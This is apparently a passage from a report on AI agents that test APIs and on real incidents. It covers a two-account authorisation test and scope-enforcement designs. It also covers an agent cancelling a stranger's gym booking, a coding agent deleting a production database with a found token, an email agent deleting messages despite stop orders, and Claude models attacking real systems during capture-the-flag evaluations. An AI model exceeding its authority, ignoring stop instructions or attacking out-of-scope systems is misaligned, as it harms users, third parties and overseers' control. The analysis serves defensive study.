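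Some of RESTifAI's features are less suitable for live systems. A user can put login credentials into the model's prompt, which loses the protection of a token that the model never sees. The tool can also run a script that resets the database before each test, which would delete members' real bookings if anyone ran it on the studio's live API. Two services in the comparison were public APIs on the internet, and the tool generated 2,213 test cases for one of them, Ohsome. The paper doesn't mention permission from the owners or a limit on the request rate. Anyone may query a public API, but its owner probably doesn't expect thousands of requests, many of them deliberately invalid.

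### Learning the wrong rule from a faulty server

A tester that learns from an API's responses may treat its bugs as correct behavior. Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RESTestBench*, using three services, 106 written requirements and 228 manually planted faults. Each requirement had a precise and a vague version. Ten models wrote tests from the requirements and were scored on the share of planted faults their tests caught.

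When the models wrote a test in one attempt, without contacting the service, the best model caught 92% of the faults from precise requirements. From vague requirements, the strongest models caught only 49% to 54%. In a second experiment, the models could run their tests and revise them up to three times. GPT-5 Nano's score for vague requirements rose from about 51% to 80% when it ran its tests on a correct server, but only to about 60% on a faulty one. Four of the models caught more faults with tests written from precise requirements in a single attempt than with tests revised against a faulty server, probably because they changed their tests to match the fault and then treated it as correct.

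The models are no longer current, but the problem depends little on how capable they are. Suppose the studio's API doesn't check who owns a booking, and a model tries to cancel someone else's. The API returns a success code, and the OpenAPI description doesn't specify who may cancel which bookings, so the model has no sign from either that anything is wrong.

A functional test checks that an API does what its users need, while a security test checks that it rejects requests the caller has no right to make. A class-booking API that doesn't check who owns a booking can pass every functional test, because members can book and cancel classes as they should. To find the flaw, the tester has to know that members may cancel only their own bookings, and needs two member accounts to test whether one can cancel the other's booking.

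### A test with two accounts

Suppose the studio agrees to a test on a separate copy of its API that holds 200 fake bookings. The studio creates accounts A and B for the tester, both with an ordinary member's permissions. The agent then sends five requests.

1. With B's token, it books a place in a class. The API returns booking 201.
2. With A's token, it books a place in the same class, as booking 202.
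3. With A's token, it cancels booking 202. This shows that cancelling works and that A's token carries bookings.write.
4. With A's token, it tries to cancel booking 201, which belongs to B.
5. With B's token, it lists B's bookings to see whether 201 is still there.

| Response to request 4 | Booking 201 afterwards | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Still there | The ownership check works for this operation |
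| Success | Gone | The API has an object-level authorisation flaw |
| Success | Still there | The response is misleading, but A did not change B's booking |
| Refused | Gone | Probably a flaw, since the record changed despite the refusal |
| Server failure | Still there | Inconclusive |

Without the third request, a refusal could mean that A's token didn't have permission to cancel anything. The fifth request is needed because a success code alone doesn't prove that the booking was cancelled.

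Every record in this test belongs to the tester. An agent that used A's token to try booking numbers from 1 to 200 would find the same flaw, but on a live API it would also cancel other members' classes. Even if it only read the bookings, it would learn when and where other members planned to attend classes. The agent should stop after cancelling one booking, because that is enough to prove the flaw.

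The result covers only one operation, so GET /members/{id} needs its own test, in which A requests B's invented record. A copy can also differ from the live API in its code or settings, so a clean result on the copy is weaker evidence about the live API. If the studio wants the test repeated on the live API, it should set up a class that no member can see, because even a test booking takes up a place.

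### Whose permission counts

The same five requests could be illegal without the studio's agreement. Suppose a member tells her assistant to check whether the studio's API is secure. She can let the assistant use her account as she would, but she can't authorise it to probe the studio's defences, because she has no right to do that herself. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both criminalise certain kinds of unauthorised access to computers, and authorisation for a test like this has to come from whoever controls the system. Opening both accounts herself would not clearly help, since the fourth request would still test a control that belongs to the studio.

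An owner can give permission in a contract with a particular tester, or to outsiders through a vulnerability disclosure policy. Such a policy typically states which systems outsiders may test, what they must not do and how to report a flaw. It may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A bug-bounty programme also pays for valid reports. An agent's operator should check whether the rules allow automated testing, because some owners accept manual testing but not scanners that send thousands of requests.

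The owner's promise doesn't cover anyone else's systems. If the studio rents its servers from a cloud company and has another firm process its payments, its permission doesn't cover those companies' own systems. An agent can easily end up there by following a link or a redirect. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) warns that if the limits exist only as text in the agent's prompt, the operator may discover the breach only by reading the report.

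### Turning an agreement into limits

The studio can write most of its agreement as rules that software enforces. Some of them fit the kind of policy check described earlier.

| Limit | The studio's rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Only the test copy of the API | Policy check and firewall |
| Paths and methods | GET and POST on /bookings; DELETE only for bookings made during the test | Policy check |
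| Accounts | A and B | Policy check, which attaches only their tokens |
| Request rate | One per second, and at most 500 a night | A counter outside the agent |
| Time | Weeknights from 22:00 to 02:00 | Policy check and the expiry time of the tokens |
| Outbound network | The test copy only | A firewall outside the agent's machine |
| Stop | Either side can end the test | The firm cuts the network, or the studio disables both accounts |

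To enforce the rule for DELETE, the check must keep a record of which bookings the agent has made. This is a little extra work for the developer, but it prevents the agent from taking the harmful shortcut of trying every booking number.

The outbound allow-list contains the only addresses the agent's machine may connect to. Testing agents need one because they often have a command line and can run programs that open their own connections, which may bypass the policy check. With encrypted traffic, the firewall that enforces the list can normally identify which machine the agent contacts but not which path or booking, so the studio needs both the firewall and the policy check. If the harness runs on a different machine, it can connect to the model provider without giving the testing machine access to the rest of the internet.

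In the design that dos Santos proposes, the client signs a grant that names the operator, the permitted hosts and URL prefixes, the strongest permitted action and the start and end times. If G is the set of requests the grant allows and C the set that the operator's own settings allow, the harness may send only requests in

G ∩ C.

The operator can therefore narrow the test, but neither the operator nor anything the agent discovers during the test can widen it. The current version signs grants with a shared secret, so anyone who can check a grant can also forge one. Dos Santos recommends that the client keep a private signing key and give the harness only the public key to check grants.

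NeuroSploit, dos Santos's open-source testing agent, implements much of this design. It rejected altered grants and grants signed with the wrong key, flagged expired ones, and removed a forbidden host from the list of permitted targets. But when the main target of a run was outside the grant, the agent probed it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. All 312 of the software's automated tests had passed, including 27 on grants and scope. Dos Santos reports this gap in his own paper, and the case suggests that an owner should ask for a trial run against a forbidden target before relying on such a system.

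### Trials on live systems

There is little evidence on how agents behave in real engagements. The most informative trial is by Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several agents, including two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, test a university's computer-science networks. The cloud-security company Wiz published a month of its own figures on its commercial tester, Red Agent, in *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series*. For comparison, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on servers they had built themselves.

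| | ARTEMIS | Red Agent | 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | About 8,000 live machines at one university | About 1,000 customer environments | 300 servers on an isolated network |
| Permission | The university's disclosure policy, with help from its IT staff | Wiz's customers | The researchers' own servers |
| Human involvement | A researcher watched every session and IT staff watched the network | Not reported | Researchers reset the servers and stopped runs at a limit |
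| Findings | 9 valid out of 11 for one version, 6 out of 11 for the other | More than 17,000, by Wiz's count | Control of 10.7% to 69.3% of servers, depending on the model |
| False positives | 18% and 45% of reports | Not reported | Not applicable, because the test checked for actual control |
| Scope violations | None observed | Not reported | Not part of the success measure |

These tests covered whole networks and applications, so they provide less evidence about APIs than the two-account test would. They do show what happens when an agent has thousands of possible targets.

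The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring gave extra credit for technically difficult findings, which ordinary penetration tests don't. The professionals made far fewer mistakes: about 2 of 71 reports were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS mistakenly reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned status code 200. The login had failed, and the server had redirected ARTEMIS to the login page, which returned the 200. A follow-up request like the fifth one in the studio's test would have caught this error.

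Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version had 45% false positives. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

To protect the university, the rules forbade destructive or excessively disruptive actions. The observers could stop an agent in three independent ways, by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting that machine's network connection. The researchers treated all systems outside the listed networks, including those of vendors and cloud providers, as out of scope, and they saw no contact with such systems.

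The absence of violations is encouraging but not strong evidence. Five agent runs in the main comparison produced findings, and the researchers ran ARTEMIS another 20 times with hints about particular flaws. If the runs are independent, zero violations in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% per run, at 95% confidence. Lin and colleagues count attacks as unsafe if they could interrupt services, damage data or deceive people, but an agent could have read more personal data than it needed to prove a flaw without breaking either rule.

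Wiz's figures are much larger and harder to assess. Over one month, Red Agent completed hundreds of thousands of scans and produced 17,000 findings, more than 5,500 of which Wiz rated high or critical. Broken access control accounted for 54% of all findings, but that category includes default passwords and pages with no login as well as missing ownership checks. Wiz reports in *Red Agent and Claude Opus* that the agent scans over 150,000 live web applications and APIs a week, so even a rare error would recur often. The figures include neither a false-positive rate nor a count of requests outside scope, so nobody outside the company can tell how many findings were real or whether the agent stayed within its customers' permission.

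Red Agent builds its list of targets from what Wiz discovers in the customer's cloud, including machines, settings and exposed API descriptions. This is safer than following links across the internet, because most of what is in that cloud presumably belongs to the customer. But finding a system there doesn't establish permission to test it. The cloud may contain a system that a supplier runs, and somebody has to exclude it before the scan begins. NeuroSploit, by contrast, is designed never to add newly discovered systems to its scope automatically.

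One of Wiz's cases shows why such limits must be enforced outside the model. Red Agent used blocked requests as clues for its next attempts, and after 96 iterations over three scans it extracted credentials and source code from a customer's service. This persistence is useful against a target's defences, but an agent that tries to get around every refusal may also try to get around a refusal from its own policy check.

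XBOW, another company with an autonomous tester, announced in 2025 that its agent had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. Testers rise in the ranking when owners accept their reports, so a high rank is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't measure how often an agent sends requests outside a programme's rules. XBOW's tester is closed-source, which is partly why Lin and colleagues released the code of ARTEMIS for other defenders to use and inspect.

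### What controlled servers can and cannot add

Luo and colleagues gave each agent a server's address and told it to gain control of the server. Each server ran one service with a publicly known flaw alongside one or three services with none. The best models succeeded on nearly 70% of the servers, and the extra services made little difference. The newest of the 19 models tested came out in December 2025, so current models very probably do better.

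A server counted as a success if the agent gained control of it in at least one of three attempts, so the best model's average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 23.1% (a third of 69.3%) to 69.3%. Because the network was isolated, the results don't show whether the agents would have stayed within bounds on an open one. The incident reports include laboratory tests in which agents did reach real systems.

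The prompt included a statement that all the testing was authorised. This was true in the experiment, but anyone could type the same sentence about a server they don't own, and a model usually cannot check it. Refusals by the model are not a dependable substitute for that check. In the university trial, Claude Code and another agent refused the task although the university had permitted it, while ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, never refused. A hostile operator can also remove any limit under their control, such as a prompt, a policy check or a firewall on their own machine.

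A single test is also weak evidence that an API is secure. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable system, with the same instructions every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85 runs, Claude in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. At these rates, three runs with the Qwen model would have about a 42% chance of producing no full exploitation, compared with about 6% for Claude.

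In the same experiment, two of the models often took a credential they had found on one service and used it on another, Qwen in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%. The other two never did, but they may have lost the credential by the time it became useful, because their harness let them see only the last five exchanges. Erdem's system was built to be attacked, so reusing the credential there did no harm. In the studio's test, however, an agent that found a manager's password could use it to open every member's record without leaving the permitted host. The agreement should therefore specify whether the agent may use credentials it finds or must only report them.

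## Incident reports: agents acting for a user

In each of the three cases below, a user gave an agent an ordinary job, the agent held or found working credentials, and it sent requests the user had not authorised. Nobody had agreed to a security test. Incident reports describe such failures on real accounts, which benchmarks with mock services cannot. But the reports usually come from the people involved, and these three depend partly on what the agent wrote about its own actions.

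### A stranger's place on a waitlist

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, asked an agent to book him into popular classes at his gym. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that users can control through WhatsApp. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. ABC News in Australia first reported the incident on 10 August, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells it with many of the agent's messages.

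The agent apparently used Bird's own membership to call the booking system's GraphQL API. This access should have covered only his own bookings, within the gym's normal booking period, but it also let the agent book classes months ahead and cancel other members' reservations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the server didn't enforce the limits that the website showed members.

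The agent went beyond Bird's authority when it made one such cancellation. It reported that it had tested cancelling on the person in first place, that the cancellation had worked, and that Bird was now third. It also reported that the API returned status code 403, a refusal, when it tried to make a reservation or join a waitlist for another member. Only cancelling lacked the check, so this is the object-level authorisation flaw from the studio example, confined to one operation.

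Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, which meant putting the stranger back on the waitlist. The agent could not do this because the API, correctly, did not allow one member to enrol another. The stranger could rejoin, but only at the back of the list.

Bird then had the agent draft an email to the software provider about the flaw, and approved the draft. The provider told ABC News that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. IBTimes UK implies that the flaw has been fixed but gives no source, so it may still exist. Nobody seems to have told the person who lost the place what happened.

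The agent's overreach and the API's flaw are separate faults, and correcting either would have prevented the harm. If the API had checked who owned the reservation, it would have refused the agent's request. Sending the request would still have been overreach, because Bird had no right to cancel a stranger's reservation and so could not give the agent that right. If the agent had only answered the question, the stranger would have kept the reservation, but the flaw would have remained. Even a tester with the provider's permission would not have needed a stranger's reservation, because two test accounts are enough.

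The Next Web also reports that the security researcher Florian Roth considers it misleading to present the agent as acting on its own, because Bird had asked for something that no legitimate feature offered. Bird's question did invite the agent to look for a way round the queue, but asking whether something is possible doesn't authorise the agent to do it, especially at another person's expense.

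Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the reservation before or after Bird asked about the waitlist, which matters for Roth's argument. The Next Web puts the cancellation first, which would mean the agent acted before Bird had typed anything about moving up the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* and a BBC report reprinted in Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* put the question first. The agent's message about the cancellation came after the question, which may explain the confusion. The provider's logs could show which order is correct.

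The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the case to 30 April but provides little independent support, because its only two reports are the ABC story and Bird's blog post. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the bot could cancel other members' reservations, but he did not say that it had done so. He later deleted the post and declined a BBC interview. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes considerable public scepticism, partly because Bird's employer sells AI products. None of this shows that the story is false, and this kind of flaw is very common. But the evidence for the cancellation is Bird's account and the agent's messages, and neither the gym nor its provider has publicly confirmed it.

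The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, commented on the case the day after the ABC report and cited no investigation of its own. ASD (2026) treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with the user's intention. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when other people may be affected.

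For online services, ASD recommends scanning software for vulnerabilities and using appropriate authentication. Authentication does not address the flaw in this case. The API evidently identified the member making the call, since it blocked him from booking for anyone else, but it did not check whether he was authorised to cancel.

### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and, without asking, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's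 hosting provider. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using.

The agent deleted the volume with an API token it had found in an unrelated file. Jer Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was account-scoped, so it worked on everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and OAuth for third-party applications. A project token could be limited to one environment.

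Crane complains that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab replies that a suitable narrower token existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped this deletion. But the workspace and project levels restrict where a token works, and Crane needed a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to make one.

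The deletion took a single request and, according to Crane, nine seconds. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, as it would have for a deployment script. A missing ownership check was the problem with the gym's API but not with this one, because the token came from the customer's own account.

Railway's dashboard already let users reverse a deletion for 48 hours, but its API did not. Another customer had found this out before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and quotes the API documentation's warning about this.

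Reports conflict on whether PocketOS recovered its data, mainly because they describe different days. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, but all reservations made after that backup were missing, and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover them. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

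Abdelwahab wrote in a later post that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Crane then confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The rental firms had already lost a working day to the data loss.

The two men also disagree about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, writes that the company stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them appear unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. He doesn't specify which copy the recovery used. On either account, Crane had no recent backup that he could restore himself.

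More frequent backups would not have solved this problem. Railway's *Backups* describes daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly backups kept for 27 days and monthly backups kept for 89 days. A customer using all three schedules could still have no usable copy if deleting the volume also removed access to its backups.

Railway extended its 48-hour soft-deletion window to deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). After checking that the caller has permission, the system schedules the volume for deletion but keeps the data. The customer can cancel within 48 hours; otherwise, the system erases the volume. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

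Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the delay would have limited that weekend's disruption to a short outage. The delay is less useful for a volume that people rarely use. If an agent deleted such a volume at 5 pm on a Friday, the recovery window would close at 5 pm on Sunday, before anyone returned to the office.

Soft deletion of a volume also doesn't help if an agent deletes records inside a database and leaves the volume in place. The owner then needs a way to return the database to an earlier moment. Railway announced commands for this in *Changelog #0306* (September 2026). The restored data goes into a separate service, so restoring to the wrong time doesn't overwrite the current database.

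Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's hosted MCP server instead of calling the API directly. The server uses short-lived tokens, lets users choose which projects to share, and limits agents to a predefined set of tools. These are improvements, but his claim that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource.

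In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports a similar failure by Railway's own built-in agent. The customer writes that the agent was asked to analyse a connection error and deleted a database and the disk that held the data. Abdelwahab writes that this agent asks the user to review all destructive operations. The customer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, or the review may have failed. Railway has not replied publicly in the forum thread, so the report remains unverified.

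### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes one of her screenshots. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox before Yue connected it to her main one.

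The agent could search Yue's mail and move messages to the trash, although it needed only read permission to make suggestions. It began moving messages in bulk, and one command in the screenshot targeted everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were deleted. The mail service had no basis for refusing these requests, because the agent was using Yue's access to her own mail and her instruction to wait appeared only in her conversation with the agent.

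At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but the deletions continued. She then ran to the computer that hosted the agent and ended them there. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she did this by killing all the processes on the computer.

Yue blames compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. She thinks the larger inbox triggered compaction and the shortened version left out her instruction. This is plausible, and would explain why weeks of testing on a small inbox hadn't revealed the problem. It doesn't explain why the agent kept going despite three new messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on.

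Yue may have been able to restore the deleted messages, because the command in the screenshot refers to trash and mail services usually keep trashed messages for some time. The press reports describe the messages as deleted and don't mention a recovery.

They don't describe any change to OpenClaw either. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is only text in the conversation, so a later compaction could remove it too. A read-only token would have blocked every deletion. If Yue had wanted the agent to delete messages with her approval, a policy check outside the model could have held each deletion until she decided, and compaction would not have affected it.

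### Undoing and stopping a wrong call

The agent in the inbox case kept deleting for several minutes, so stopping it sooner would have saved some messages. At the gym and at PocketOS, a single request did the damage. For repeated calls, the loss is roughly

loss = harmful calls per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

Suppose an agent at the fitness studio cancels one booking per second, and the studio takes two minutes to notice and one more to stop it. By then, the agent will have cancelled 180 of the 200 bookings. With a limit of one cancellation per minute, it would have cancelled about three. Stopping the agent does not reverse the calls it has already made, so owners also need ways to undo them.

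| Control | Gym | PocketOS | Inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Could have preserved the stranger's place | Would have allowed a quick recovery | The trash folder probably provided it |
| Separate backups | Could have shown the provider the original order of the waitlist | Would have let Crane restore recent data himself | Would matter if the agent had emptied the trash |
| Revoking the credential | Too late after one call | Too late after one call | Could have ended the deletions |
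| Stop control outside the agent | Too late after one call | Too late after one call | Worked once Yue reached the computer |

Delayed deletion works only if somebody notices the deletion and has the authority to reverse it. In the gym case, neither Bird nor his agent had the right to restore the stranger's place. A better design would notify the person whose booking was cancelled and let them reverse the cancellation. The studio could, for example, hold a cancelled place for 15 minutes, although members on the waitlist would wait that much longer for it. The credential used to cancel the booking should not be able to shorten the delay, or an agent that meets an obstacle could remove that protection as well.

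Some actions cannot be undone. Once an agent has emailed a medical note to a stranger, deleting the sent copy doesn't reverse the disclosure. Such actions need a delay before they take effect; for example, the email could be held in an outbox for a few minutes.

Backups have to be separated by permissions as well as by physical location. A copy in another data centre offers little protection if the same token can delete both it and the original. PocketOS needed a recent backup that its everyday tokens could not access and that its own staff could restore.

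Revoking a credential is meant to stop an API from accepting it. Revocation can take effect immediately if the API checks each token against a central record. Some APIs check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires, though a short lifetime limits that risk.

The owner also has to revoke the right credential. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had assigned to it, so revoking the agent's own access would have left that token working. An owner who doesn't know which token an agent is using may have to revoke every token it could have found, which will also interrupt legitimate programs that use them.

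A stop control should work whatever the model outputs. Yue's messages were just more input to the agent she was trying to stop. A button on her phone that ended the agent's process, or set a separate policy check to deny every call, would not have depended on the model's response. The observers in the university trial had such controls.

Ending an agent's process may not stop all of its activity. An API can still complete a request it has already received, and any programs or scheduled tasks the agent started may keep running. Whoever stops an agent should also block its credentials and check for anything it left running.

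### How often this happens, and why

Three cases cannot show how often agents take unauthorised actions. That would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many of those included an unauthorised action. Incident databases record some of the failures but do not count the tasks that went well.

Public cases are also unusual. Crane and Yue posted about their own losses, and both had an obvious reason to attract attention, since Crane wanted his data back and Yue works on AI safety. The Railway customer whose database disappeared wrote a short forum post that got no public reply. Many users probably tell nobody about their losses, and others may never notice them.

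Claude Opus 4.6 was the model in both the gym and PocketOS cases, but that doesn't show it was worse than its competitors. It may have been popular with people who gave agents broad access that spring. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually reject behaviour like that of Bird's agent. The article gives no test results to support this, and several newer models still overreached regularly in the controlled experiments.

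The reports are also weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not verified this, and had broken rules it had been given. The model wrote this explanation after the event, when the conversation already included the rules and the outcome. A model can write a plausible explanation from that material without any access to what caused the earlier call.

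The replies Yue and Bird got from their agents add little to what each user already believed, because models often agree with a user who accuses them of a mistake. When Yue told her agent that it had deleted emails without her approval, it answered that she was right to be upset. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the gym agent as writing that it should have been more careful.

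The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details of that story because the chatbot supplied some of them. The same caution applies to what an agent says about facts as well as about its motives. In the gym case, the agent's messages are the source for the claims that the API refused two operations and accepted a third. The agent may have reported the responses accurately, but the accounts don't mention whether it checked the waitlist again before telling Bird that he had moved up.

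Investigators can check some parts of an agent's explanation against other records. Railway's request log should show which token the agent used and when. A complete record of the agent's tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. Investigators could not use either record to confirm that the agent "guessed".

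## Incident reports: agents in security tests that reached real systems

Bird, Crane and Yue had each given an agent an ordinary job. In the incidents below, organisations that test AI models told agents to attack an invented target, and the agents also attacked real systems whose owners had not agreed to be tested. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises or similar. The tester makes up a company, hides secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the agent to break in and find it. Testers usually leave the method open because they want to learn what the model can do. The engagement scope is therefore unusually important, because an agent with permission to break into one machine needs a way to tell it apart from all the others.

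### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, which spanned six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026).

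In all six runs, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model actually had a live connection, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises, knew about it. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, which is normal for tests of this kind.

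In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the earlier search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents occurred in seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

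| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | A third party's machine, with personal information about one person | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company with almost the same name as the invented one; in one run it deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
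| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a public software registry as its way in | 15 outside systems, which ran its malicious package, and a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine had shut down on schedule after 24 hours | One company's application and files | It stopped after recognising a real company |

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have reported the incidents. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The registry's security systems did remove the malicious package within an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware.

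Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular in one passage and to a misconfiguration in others. These are slightly different faults, since a misunderstanding could mean each company thought the other had closed the connection. Either way, testing the connection before the first run would have shown that it was open. Anthropic writes that both companies could have checked the network and read the logs more carefully. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and was also conducting its own investigation.

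The owners of the attacked systems may see these incidents as crimes. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, told SC Media (*Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*) that a victim's criminal complaint would oblige prosecutors to investigate, and to bring charges if an offence seemed plausible. Prosecutors in many countries have more discretion than he describes.

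### How three models responded to signs of a real target

Opus 4.7 didn't stop in any of the four runs, although it described the company as real in its written reasoning each time. In two runs, it also reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, the correct year. When security scanners began to install the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

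The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It therefore broke into a company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and ended the attack.

In its July post, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, saw different clues and left their targets for different reasons.

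The warning was well founded. For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed the end of the internal model's run many times from the point where it had stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

### What the replays add

A replay restarts a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, usually after researchers have changed something the model can read there. This lets them test what a behaviour depends on, which they can't do with the original run alone.

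When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. The researchers then replayed the incident with stronger evidence that the target was real, added at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

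An explicit statement in the tool response worked much better. When a line identified the host as live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorisation to access the company's system 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted that authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed this rate (67%). A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A forceful note from the operator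 cut the rate to zero.

Warning these models that some machines might be real would have done little to restrain Opus 4.7, because it already described its target as real. A list of permitted targets would have addressed both cases.

The effect of such a list also depends on how recently the model read it. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The reminder was still in the text in these replays, whereas Yue's instruction to her email agent may have disappeared when the harness shortened the conversation.

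Two of the models would have ended their tasks if they had been able to. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort after cutting off its own target, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times, before or after it reached the third party's machine. In replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target.

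The replays are limited evidence. Another model simulated the responses to later tool calls, and models graded most of the results. Each replay started from a transcript that already contained many steps towards an attack, which may have encouraged the model to continue. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

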